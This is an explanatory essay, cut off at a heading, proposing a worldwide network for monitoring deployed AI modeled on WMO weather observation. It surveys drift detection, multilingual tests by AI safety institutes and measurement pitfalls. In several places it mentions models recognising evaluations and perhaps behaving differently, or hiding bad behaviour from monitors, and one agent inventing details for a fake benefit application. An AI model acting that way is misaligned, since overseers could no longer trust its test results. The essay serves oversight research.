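# Monitoring deployed AI worldwide with a shared network modeled on weather observation

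## How weather services pool observations, and what the same would mean for AI

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) is the United Nations agency that sets common rules for observing the weather and exchanging the results. It has 193 member countries and territories. Most run their own weather services, with their own staff and instruments. They share readings because a service using only its own country's data can forecast only a few hours ahead, perhaps a day.

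AI systems are similarly hard to observe. People in most countries use them, often through products built on the same few models, but the evidence of how they behave is scattered among company logs, regulators' files, press reports and academic tests. In a network modeled on weather observation, national or regional observers would monitor the AI systems in use around them, using the same methods, and pool their findings. Nobody had built such a network by the end of 2026, though several of its parts exist in some form.

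### From a balloon in Australia to a forecast abroad

*WMO Systems for Global and National Benefit* (Rea, 2025) traces one measurement through the system. An observer in Giles, central Australia, releases a weather balloon at midnight Greenwich time, which is morning in Giles. The balloon carries temperature and humidity instruments and a GPS tracker, which records the balloon's drift to give wind speed and direction. It climbs more than 20 kilometres in a little over an hour and then bursts. By then the ground station has a file with readings for every two minutes of the ascent.

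Twice a day, observers at more than a thousand sites release weather balloons at the same moment, according to WMO's *How does the observing system work?* The timing matters because a forecast starts from a picture of the whole atmosphere at one instant. Consistent methods matter too. In Eos' *Science Without Borders* (2023), a magazine history of the WMO, the climatologist Randy Cerveny describes the very basic founding idea that a temperature from New Zealand should be measured under the same conditions and with the same type of instrument as one from Britain or the United States. WMO standards now cover how manufacturers build and calibrate the instruments, how observers use them and how services interpret the data.

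The Giles station sends its file to the Bureau of Meteorology, Australia's national weather service, which immediately makes it available to every connected service through the WMO Information System. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which a group of European states set up in the 1970s, receives the file, checks it for errors and adds it to a database of current observations. Centres in China, Russia, the United States and several other countries do the same. The file joins readings from ships, buoys, aircraft and satellites. WMO (2026) puts the total at more than 100 million observations a day.

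At each centre the readings feed a global model, a program that represents the atmosphere as a three-dimensional grid and uses physical laws to calculate how conditions at each point will change. In 1904 the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes divided forecasting into two tasks, establishing the present state of the atmosphere and working out how one state turns into the next. For the first task, the centre combines the Giles profile with all the other data that has arrived to estimate the starting state. The model then runs forward from there. Weather travels, so a gap or an error in the data over one region affects forecasts elsewhere within days. *WMO Data Exchange* (Riishojgaard, Zillman and colleagues, 2021) explains that, for this reason, a forecast for any country beyond a few days needs data from the rest of the globe.

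The global forecasts then go back to national weather services. *WMO Data Policy for the 21st Century* (Adrian, Jean and colleagues, 2021) divides the whole chain into six steps. Observation, exchange and global prediction need worldwide coordination, while preparing national forecasts, delivering them to users and acting on them fall mostly to individual countries. Many national services run a finer model of their own territory, but it needs values at its edges for as long as the forecast lasts, and those usually come from a global model. Australia therefore gets back forecasts based on its own balloon reading and everyone else's. Poorer services gain more, since few of them could run a global model. Rea, a former WMO director of infrastructure, credits these forecasts with helping Cambodia issue early evacuation alerts before Tropical Cyclone Soulik in 2024.

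Forecasts produced in hindsight are better evidence for the value of the extra observations than testimonials from members. ECMWF has used a single modern forecasting system to produce them for every year since 1950, using only the observations that existed at the time. Because the system stays the same, changes in accuracy from year to year come mainly from the data. Riishojgaard and colleagues report a very large improvement for Australia and New Zealand around 1979, when an international experiment added new satellites and surface instruments. Forecasts for Europe, which already had dense observations, improved less. From then on, forecasts for the two regions were of largely similar quality.

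### How rival countries came to share

In the 1850s, the telegraph made it possible to pool observations quickly enough to map the weather over a large area as it happened. *Meteorology as Infrastructural Globalism* (Edwards 2006), the main scholarly history of the subject, describes how the smaller European countries soon realized they would always need data from outside their own borders. In 1873 weather services from Europe and the United States founded the International Meteorological Organization (IMO) to agree on standards for measurement and exchange.

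It was a voluntary association of weather services that placed no obligations on governments, and members often ignored its standards. The weakness showed in the Réseau Mondial, or worldwide network, which a French meteorologist proposed in 1905. Its modest aim was to compile monthly and annual averages of pressure, temperature and rainfall from about 500 land stations. Observers used different methods, and most of the data came by post. The volume for 1911 appeared in 1917, later ones took up to thirteen years, and the series stopped with the data for 1932.

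By the 1930s the IMO's leaders wanted government backing. War delayed the change, but 31 governments signed a convention in 1947, and it came into force in 1950, replacing the IMO with the WMO. The WMO still could not compel its members, who could decline a recommendation by notifying the secretary-general and giving reasons. The Soviet Union kept observing every two hours when most others preferred every three. Edwards argues that common practice spread slowly, through constant technical meetings, peer pressure, training, and donated equipment with the standards built in.

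Satellites prompted the next step. In September 1961 President Kennedy proposed to the UN General Assembly that all nations cooperate on weather prediction, and in December the Assembly asked the WMO for a plan. Harry Wexler of the United States and Viktor Bugaev of the Soviet Union worked on the plan together. WMO's *The World Weather Watch at 50* (2013) quotes Bugaev's aim that any country "could receive meteorological information on any scale." The WMO's congress approved the World Weather Watch in April 1963, and implementation began in 1967. Its three parts handled observing, telecommunication and data processing, and its centres operated at world, regional and national levels.

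The WMO's short history, WMO's *20th century*, describes the two superpowers setting aside their political differences. Edwards gives more weight to self-interest. Jet aircraft and ballistic missiles flew through winds that no one country could measure, and military planners wanted to know where nuclear fallout would drift. The new computer models performed poorly where observations were missing. Satellite operators still needed foreign data because, as Blum (2019) points out in *The Weather Machine*, calibrating the satellites took surface readings from a wider area than ever before. Governments also had less open motives, since public weather satellites gave cover to spy satellites and made it harder for anyone to object to cameras overhead.

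The exchange continued even through the missile crisis of 1962, when Cuba and the United States kept up their routine swaps of weather data. Two years later the Soviet and American services opened a direct facsimile line between Moscow and the Washington area. *Weather Satellites and the Ethos of Global Collaboration in the Cold War* (Callahan, 2014) calls this "Cold Line" the political basis of the World Weather Watch. That may be too strong, since the congress had approved the plan a year before. NASA's deputy administrator at the time, Hugh Dryden, described the joint space work, including the weather link, as "limited coordination of programs and exchange of information rather than true cooperation," according to *The Partnership*, a history of the later Apollo-Soyuz mission.

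Countries have also withheld information. The Soviet Union concealed the positions of some stations near its northern borders, and China shared no weather data before 1956. Russia stopped supplying weather radar data two weeks before it attacked Ukraine in 2022, although the WMO's then secretary-general told Eos that essential data was still being shared. Countries have been able to pool observations without fully trusting each other, as long as each wanted the others' readings more than it wanted to hide its own, at least for a basic set of measurements.

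### What it means to monitor a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system is an AI model in real use, together with the software, settings and tools around it. A bank's customer-service assistant and a hospital's note-taking program count as two systems even if they run on the same model, because each has its own instructions, data and users.

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) wrote *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, after three workshops and a review of 87 papers. They define post-deployment monitoring as any measurement, continuous or not, made once a system is in at least partial working operation. The definition covers the system and whatever interacts with it directly, but not measures of society at large, such as how many firms have adopted AI.

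Developers now commonly test their systems before release, and Rao and colleagues regard those tests as valuable, but they mostly take place in controlled settings. The same input can produce different outputs between runs, so a short trial samples only part of what a system may do. Real users do more varied things than any test script covers. Servers, filters and connected tools also affect the result, and a company may change any of them after the test.

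Some problems with an AI system can arise only after people start using it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists shifts in the data a system receives, users who adapt their behaviour to its outputs, and unintended uses. Its example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into posting abuse within a day of its launch in 2016.

Some AI models can detect when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. Meteorologists don't face this difficulty, because the weather doesn't change in response to being measured.

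*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that both NIST's risk profile for generative AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI call for monitoring after release. It sorts the available data into three kinds: how businesses build models into their products, how people use those products, and incidents and wider effects. Methods for collecting usage data, such as activity logs and user feedback, differ between companies, seldom follow a standard and raise unsettled privacy questions. Participants in NIST's workshops also complained that organisations share too little about incidents and about the components of their systems. AI monitoring today therefore somewhat resembles meteorology before 1873, with many observers but little agreement on what to record or whom to send it to.

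### The counterpart network

In an AI network, each node would be a national or regional organisation that observes AI systems in its area and shares the results. A node in Kenya, for example, would give a fixed set of prompts and tasks to the assistants on sale there, in Swahili and English, on the same days as nodes in Brazil and Japan. These scheduled tests would correspond to weather balloon launches. The node would also collect incident reports from hospitals, schools, companies and the public, describing failures that caused harm or could have, much as weather services collect reports of storms. It would record the test results and incident reports in a common format, with the model version, language and date, and send them to an exchange open to every other node. One or more centres would combine the data to show which failures occur where and what changed after a model update. The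 Kenyan node would receive these findings, along with warnings of faults that other nodes had met first.

Countries pool weather observations because storms cross borders, but the reason to pool observations of AI is that countries use the same models. A fault found in one place suggests that the same fault exists elsewhere, and after an update it may appear everywhere at once. This evidence is weaker the more local settings and languages change the model's behaviour. Weather services also made most of their own observations and could trade them, whereas much of the information about AI use belongs to the developers, who have less to gain from publishing their failures.

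### The Global AI Observatory and other proposals

The nearest published plan dates from July 2023. Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023), in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, argued that governments cannot sensibly regulate what they do not understand, and that existing facts about AI are scattered or deliberately secret. The group, from University College London, MIT and several research organisations, wanted an international body with six activities:

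1. Keep a global database of incident reports in a standard form, including each system's purpose and details of its training and evaluation.
2. Maintain a register of the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects, judged by the number of people affected, the hours they spend with the system and the stakes. Ideally the observatory would also set rules for outside access to models.
3. Bring together basic facts about the field, such as spending, geography and uses.
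4. Run working groups on the effects of AI, good and bad, in areas such as jobs, education, media and health care.
5. Offer governments options for policy, including model laws.
6. Publish an annual report on the state of AI, with predictions about technologies likely to go live in the next two or three years.

Mulgan and colleagues modeled their proposed observatory on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the WMO and the UN Environment Programme set up in 1988. The IPCC's scientists assess research and report to governments, but they do not make observations. Like the IPCC, the observatory would choose its contributors from nominations by member organizations and leave decisions to governments, but it would have to work far faster. It would gather some new evidence from the incident database and from thousands of scientists and citizens. The plan has no regional observers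 and no tests on a common schedule.

That is a large omission, because the climate panel could draw on an existing observing network. Edwards argues that governments came to accept the IPCC's unwelcome findings because the weather network had become so standardised, measurements had accumulated, and scientists had reconciled records that had seemed to conflict. How much of the political shift this explains is debatable, but international weather exchange was more than a century old when the panel began work. An AI panel would start with nothing comparable to assess.

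*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants liked how the IPCC draws on many independent models but noted that its need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred low estimates. AI developers have similar reasons to play down risk. The workshop's discussion points to a role for institutions that collect incident reports and usage data to prompt a review of earlier assumptions, which is closer to what a weather service does.

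Other proposals draw on different precedents. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) proposes that governments combine information on model use, applications and incidents, and borrows from information sharing in other industries. *Beyond Training* (2026) instead uses drug safety as its model, where doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects to a regulator after a medicine goes on sale. This model is attractive because the regulator looks at the product as people use it and does not have to rely on a reporting channel that the company controls.

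No published design appears to apply the weather network to AI, so anyone who wants one has to assemble it from these separate proposals. Meteorology adds routine readings. Drug regulators hear about a medicine when someone suspects it has done harm, but weather stations also report on calm days, and without those reports nobody could judge how unusual a storm was.

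## Deciding what the network should measure

Weather services collect two kinds of data. Stations take instrument readings on a schedule, whatever the weather. People send in storm reports when they see something such as hail, a flooded road or a tornado.

About 11,000 stations on land measure pressure, wind, temperature and humidity at least every three hours, and often hourly, according to WMO's *Observation components of the Global Observing System*. Burt (2024) points out in *Observing hours and time standards* that stations should all use the same period for each measurement, as well as the same hour. A rainfall total that starts at midnight is hard to compare with one that starts at nine.

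Storm reports are less orderly. The US National Weather Service gathers them from emergency managers, police, trained volunteer spotters, its own damage surveys, newspapers, insurers and the public. NCEI, the national climate archive, publishes them in its *Storm Events Database*, which it updates 75 to 90 days after the end of each month. Radar can show that a storm might produce a tornado, but a person often has to confirm that one has reached the ground, so the National Weather Service tells its spotters that they provide "ground truth."

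Each kind of data misses things. Hail can fall between two stations without touching either. A storm over empty land may go unreported, so a lack of reports doesn't prove that the day was calm.

### Readings and reports for AI

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) have already run a very simple scheduled test of AI models, described in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They sent the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, the online addresses through which other software reaches a model. A language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next, and the researchers recorded these probabilities for the first fragment of each reply. The probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, partly because servers process many users' requests together, so the researchers averaged repeated samples and looked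 for shifts too large to be chance.

The team found 37 suspected changes. In laboratory trials, the method could detect a single step of additional training. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. The method's main limit is access. On OpenRouter, a service that connects users to several hundred models, only 23 percent of the endpoints the team could reach returned the probabilities the method needs.

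Like a thermometer, the test is cheap, can be used often, and measures something narrow. It shows that something changed, but not what changed or whether the change matters to users. It can't distinguish a capability shift, which is a change in what a system can do, from a change in how the system usually responds. To detect a capability shift, a node would have to give the system real tasks and score the results.

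Incident reports alone would miss the many failures that nobody notices. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025), which draws on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, e-commerce and other industries, describes machine-learning systems as failing silently, by making wrong decisions rather than crashing. Teams in four of the seven groups tracked real-world results such as sales or prevented losses, but they struggled to trace changes in those results back to the model. Sometimes the system's own output limits what a team can measure. When a website recommends one article, for example, its operators can't observe how the reader would have responded to another.

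Suppose a node tests a medical assistant in Swahili every month, using 100 questions with known answers. The assistant gets 96 right in March and 81 in April. The scores show that the assistant got worse, roughly when, and by how much on those questions, but not whether any patient was harmed. Then a clinic reports that the assistant gave a nurse an adult dose for a small child, a mistake that none of the 100 questions covered. The report reveals a kind of failure and its consequences, though not how common it is. The node can add questions about children's doses to the next test to find out, and other nodes can check for the same fault in their languages.

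### What practitioners want to monitor

The NIST study by Rao and colleagues is the broadest survey of what people in the field think they should measure. Its workshops in April and May 2025 drew about 200 outside experts, along with staff from more than ten US federal agencies. The team started with 23 papers and found more through citations and participants' suggestions. Reviewers then sorted the workshop comments and passages from the papers into six categories of monitoring.

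| Category | What monitors want to know | One difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Few reliable reference answers to check outputs against |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system of high quality, and clear to the people using it? | Little knowledge of who the users are and what they want |
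| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Systems that may hide bad behaviour from monitors |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and other rules? | Complicated rules that differ from place to place |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Harms spread so thinly that no single incident record captures them |

Some problems affect all six. Organisations lack trusted guidelines for monitoring, and methods that suit one use may not suit another. Monitoring can expose private data, costs money and needs experts who are hard to hire. Companies have little incentive to disclose their failures. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to get rather than where the answer is likely to be. A new network would be prone to this from the start,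 since English-language chatbots are the easiest systems to test.

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which gave more attention to security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may be neglecting how people and AI systems affect each other. Workshop participants also complained that current efforts concentrate on incidents, whose reporting depends heavily on news coverage, and one asked how to take a longer view. Scheduled tests would partly address these last two concerns.

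A worldwide network could measure functionality best, because its nodes can give the same tasks to the same products without a company's help. Incident reports and user surveys could cover part of human factors. For security, nodes could repeat known attacks, though publishing new ones would help attackers. Nodes could also time responses and record outages, but they couldn't observe the causes of an outage, which lie inside the company. Compliance belongs mainly with national regulators, who could use a node's results as evidence. Measuring large-scale impacts would require surveys and economic statistics collected over years.

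The study dealt only with individual systems, so an organisation could monitor its own system in all six categories without learning how many other systems share a fault or which countries have no monitoring. Providing that information is the strongest reason to have a network.

### Counting use as well as failures

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice 100 times in a month, in one million medical conversations. A year later it does so 200 times a month, in three million conversations. The number of failures has doubled, but the rate has fallen by a third, from 100 per million conversations to about 67. The number of conversations is the exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could have happened. Without it, the system would appear to be getting worse.

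Crash counts for self-driving cars are easy to misread. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes, but *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the reports don't show how far the cars drove. A company with more cars on the road will usually have more crashes to report, even if its cars are safer. The taxi company Waymo knew its own mileage, so an analysis covering 7.14 million miles with no human driver could compare its crash rates with estimates for human drivers. Such a comparison is fair only if both groups drove on similar roads in similar conditions. Severe crashes are so rare that demonstrating a difference takes hundreds of millions of miles.

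Most AI systems have no built-in measure of how much they are used, so researchers look for substitutes. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) estimates the number of image-faking tools in use from the "stars" people use to bookmark the software on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Stars are a weak proxy because people can star a tool and never install it.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when people in the United States sought support about it. The news-based AI Incident Database held two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold rise. The paper's estimate of harmful conversations rose much less, from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Conversations seeking this kind of support tripled, from about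 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from roughly 60 percent to 33 percent even as the number of people at risk grew.

These figures are rough. OpenAI had published the share of its users who have such conversations and the proportion of good and bad replies from several of its models, and Mengesha and colleagues applied both to every other chatbot. OpenAI had also scored replies from deliberately challenging conversations, so the harmful share may be too high. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty, their simulation gave a 59 percent chance that use was growing while harm per conversation fell, and a 10 percent chance that harm per conversation was rising. In the remaining cases, it could not classify the trend.

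Across AI as a whole, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also finds that use is growing substantially faster than incidents. But its incident index is noisy because it mixes actual harm with blocked attempts at misuse and allegations in lawsuits. A network should record these separately and publish totals as well as rates. A falling rate suggests that safeguards are improving, but a health ministry planning crisis services needs to know how many people are affected.

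Scheduled tests avoid part of the problem because the node records how many questions it asked, so 19 wrong answers out of 100 can be reported as a 19% error rate. That rate describes the test, though, and real users may ask a different mix of easy and hard questions.

### Where the comparison with weather breaks down

Weather stations measure quantities such as pressure, temperature, humidity and wind largely because the physical equations used in forecasting require them. No comparable equations predict an AI system's behaviour next month from its behaviour today, so the network's members would have to decide which failures matter most and revise the list as products change. Bjerknes divided forecasting into two tasks, establishing the present state of the atmosphere and calculating how it will change. The network's members could attempt the first task for AI, but they would have no reliable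 method for the second.

AI systems also change when companies decide to change them. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions for Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, reached users. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the other. A network could have detected these incidents quickly, but it could not have predicted any of them from earlier readings.

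Outsiders often don't know that a model has changed. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently leads to. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. None of the nine gave outsiders enough information to confirm that they were using the model from the company's published safety tests.

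This affects how long a measurement stays useful. A temperature reading becomes less useful for forecasting at a fairly predictable pace, but an AI test result may hold for months and then become worthless overnight. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) observes that nothing in the result shows that it has expired. This can happen even when the model stays the same, because the company can change how it delivers the model. A cheap hourly check like the one with the letter "x" could tell nodes when to repeat their longer tests.

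Finally, some AI systems recognise tests and may react to them, whereas air doesn't react to thermometers. Developers can also train a model to do well on questions they have seen. Participants in the NIST workshops raised this danger, calling it Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being informative once people try to score well on it. The network would therefore have to keep some questions secret and replace others.

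The weather comparison applies better to the practical side of observing. Nodes would still need to take routine readings during quiet periods. They would also need to use the same methods at the same times to tell differences between countries from differences between tests.

### Could developers do this alone?

A few companies already see most AI chatbot use. Mengesha and colleagues put OpenAI's share of users at around 60 percent by the end of 2025, down from about 80 percent at the start of 2024. OpenAI's records cover far more real conversations than public observers could sample. Governments might therefore do better to ask a few developers for figures than to set up monitoring nodes around the world.

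This objection is right for some harms. People rarely report a private conversation about self-harm, and it seldom reaches the news unless someone dies. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that measuring harms this private or diffuse calls for company data or surveys, because incident reports will not capture them. They could not have made their own estimate without OpenAI's figures.

But developers have a stake in the result. Lin and colleagues discuss the example of Waymo, whose mileage records made a proper comparison possible but whose business depended on the answer. They don't reject company analyses for that reason, but they ask companies to be open about their definitions and methods, and want independent researchers to repeat the work where they can. AI companies' terms can hinder this independent work. Six of the nine that Abraham and Bucknall studied either restricted performance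 testing or banned competitive uses in language that could discourage outside evaluators.

Developers also lose track of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Participants in the NIST workshops called these models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract." Nearly all the suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected were in open-weight models, most of them on the servers of hosting companies such as Chutes, Fireworks and Nebius. The original developers may not have made those changes or had any way of knowing about them.

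Even when a developer can read every conversation, it often can't see what happened next. A hospital's note-taking program might write a fluent summary of an appointment that leaves out an allergy. Someone would need the patient's file to discover the omission, and only the hospital would know whether a doctor relied on the summary. Local observers are better placed to find such failures and to collect them from many hospitals that use different products. They will still need developers' usage counts to work out how common the failures are.

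## Running the same tests from many places

Nodes could begin scheduled tests without waiting for companies to share their records. The difficulty is making a score from Nairobi comparable with one from Tokyo, and this month's score comparable with last month's. A network could use a procedure like this:

1. Members choose the tasks. These should resemble real use, and graders must be able to tell a good answer from a bad one.
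2. They publish some tasks so that outsiders can check the method, and keep the rest secret from developers.
3. Fluent speakers translate each task and adapt names, laws and prices to the place.
4. Every node uses the same settings, such as the free version of a product, with web search on and a new conversation for each question.
5. All nodes run the tests on the same day and save the replies, with the metadata needed to interpret them.
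6. People grade the replies, or another AI model does so and people check a sample.
7. Each node compares its score with its own earlier scores, and then compares the change with what other nodes found.

Test questions gradually lose their secrecy because nodes have to send them to the company's servers, so the network would have to retire questions regularly. When weather services replace a thermometer, they often run the old and new instruments side by side for a while. Nodes could do the same with old and new questions.

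### The same news questions in 18 countries

Journalists have come closest to doing this on a large scale. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, brought together 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages. Each broadcaster asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. The organisers chose questions that audiences had asked, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Journalists then graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and slanted wording that wasn't in the cited source.

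They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Poor sourcing affected 31% and inaccuracy 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, while the other three ranged from 30% to 37%.

The results also depended on the question. Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found significant problems in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A network that replaced hard questions with easy ones between runs could report a large improvement in a model that hadn't changed.

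The study doesn't quite reproduce everyday use. Journalists at each broadcaster told the assistants to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible, and according to Search Engine Journal, many broadcasters lifted technical blocks that normally keep assistants from accessing their content. Each broadcaster also graded its own set of answers, so some differences between countries may come from how strictly each one graded.

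It was also close to a single measurement, since the broadcasters collected all the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Only the BBC had an earlier round to compare with. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%, but the second round used a new set of questions, so better assistants may not explain the whole improvement. The EBU and its members wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, an article from AIB, a broadcasters' trade association. No 2026 repeat seems to have appeared. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still cited the October 2025 figures.

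For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, but in only one country. Its staff graded the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Some chatbots gave outdated information as current. Several described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, a mistake that a test written for a worldwide audience would probably miss. Full Fact also found a handful of clear inconsistencies, so a node that asked each question only once might mistake an unlucky reply for a change in the model.

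### Joint tests by government institutes

Governments already have a group that could organise such tests, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

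The group has published three joint tests: a pilot in November 2024, a multilingual test in February 2025 and a test of AI agents in July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later one. The members met in Seoul in 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes their first guidance document, on how to keep settings and scoring comparable.

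In the multilingual test, the institutes examined whether safeguards hold outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members turned about 700 English prompts into more than 6,000 in nine other languages and gave them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. On average, human graders found 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English.

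Even an accurately translated prompt could fail to test what it was meant to. One prompt was designed to get the models to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian institute, which graded the Cantonese replies under Canadian law, pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless.

Grading also caused problems. A third AI model judged the replies, and human reviewers disagreed with it on 18.9% of the Japanese replies and 15% of the Telugu ones. The most common reason was that a reply opened with a warning and then gave harmful details, which the AI judge often accepted. If a judge makes the same errors every month, they partly cancel out when a node compares runs. But the company behind the judge may update it too, which could shift every node's scores at once. A node can avoid this by downloading an open-weight judge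 and leaving it unchanged.

The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that can use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a task. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, involving fraud or the leaking of private information. The two agents passed 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. These figures reflect both safety and competence, because an agent could fail a harmless task either by leaking a password or by being unable to use the tools. Failures to carry out harmless tasks were common, at around 30% in English.

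Agents were also harder to test across languages. Sometimes a translator changed a name in the task but not in the accompanying tool's code, and the tool stopped working. At a node where nobody had checked the translation, this would look like a local fault in the AI system.

### Testing in many languages from one place

The two exercises covered many languages, but Singapore ran most of the tests. It ran the main tests in every language for the multilingual exercise, and for the fraud and leakage part of the agent exercise. Other institutes mostly translated prompts and graded the replies. Australia and Japan repeated part of the multilingual test on their own to see whether a different computing setup changed the results.

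Adan and colleagues traced what each member did in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote new tasks and tools about fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent test, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring methods. No record shows Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise, and public documents don't show whether they chose this arrangement. In the agent test, the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, so the people best able to spot the errors had little control over the judges.

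Where an institute runs a test matters little for an open-weight model it has downloaded. Location matters more for products on sale, because a company may use different filters, instructions or model versions in different countries. To detect such differences, a Kenyan node would need its own accounts and the ability to repeat a test at any time.

Raw scores in different languages are hard to compare even when every node does its work well. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on the same tasks in English and ten other languages. Success rates were 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points lower outside English, depending on the agent, with a task counted as solved if any of three attempts worked. Some of the gap may come from the translations, which were done by machine and only partly checked by experts. A Kenyan node should therefore compare its Swahili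 score with its own earlier Swahili scores, and can then check whether other nodes saw a change of similar size.

### The prime-number test

A 2023 study shows how badly a comparison over time can mislead. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks, including saying whether a number was prime. The first version of the paper reported that accuracy on this task fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many people took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

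Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, noticed that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so they tried numbers that weren't. They found that the March version nearly always answered that a number was prime, while the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't. Neither version could reliably tell primes from other numbers. The score fell because the model's usual answer had changed, not because it had lost an ability. The score of 2.4% was a clue, since a model that had lost the ability and was guessing would have been right about half the time.

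Chen and colleagues later repeated the test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, and accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. They attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to work step by step.

Their programming test had a similar flaw. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as code without editing dropped from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version had started adding formatting marks around the code. This was a nuisance for anyone whose software relied on the old format, but it wasn't evidence that the model had become worse at programming.

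Nodes can guard against such mistakes by including questions with opposite answers and wording each one in several ways. When a score drops, they should read a sample of the replies before announcing that a model has lost an ability. They could also repeat the test with clearer instructions. If the score recovers, the model probably still had the ability.

### Detecting a silent change

A node can also check whether a model has changed without grading its answers. The hourly test with the letter "x" does this cheaply, but it works only where the endpoint returns the probabilities behind each reply.

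In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared models using only the text of their replies. They collected several replies to each prompt from a commercial endpoint and several from a copy of the model they knew to be genuine, then used a statistical test to estimate whether both batches could plausibly have come from the same model. With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test typically detected an altered model about 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 endpoints offering four of Meta's open-weight Llama models, and 11 gave replies that didn't match those produced by the weights Meta had published.

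Nodes have no genuine copy of a closed model to compare with, but they could save a large batch of the model's replies and test later batches against it. This would reveal a change since the first batch, but not whether the first batch came from the model the company advertised.

Little is known about how well monitoring methods work in everyday service. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool. Only nine had evaluated it on a live system, and 45 gave no formal evaluation. A new network should therefore test its alarms on known changes, such as a company's announced updates, before relying on them to find unannounced changes.

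### When a model recognises the test

Recent models often recognise when they are being tested, and Seah and colleagues saw signs of this in at least seven English tasks. In one, an agent invented personal details for a false social security application, then advised using such simulations "responsibly and ethically," which suggests it had realised the application wasn't real.

If recognising a test always raised a model's score by the same amount, nodes could still detect changes over time. But an update might make a model better at spotting tests. Its safety score could then rise while its behaviour towards customers stayed the same or got worse.

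The problem is probably smaller for plain factual questions, where a model gains little by acting differently, than for tasks that tempt it to do something harmful. Realistic prompts and tools help. In the agent exercise, a simulated version of the code-sharing site GitHub didn't accept search terms that work on the real site. Small mistakes like this can make an agent fail and may also show it that the setting is artificial.

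### How many prompts a test needs

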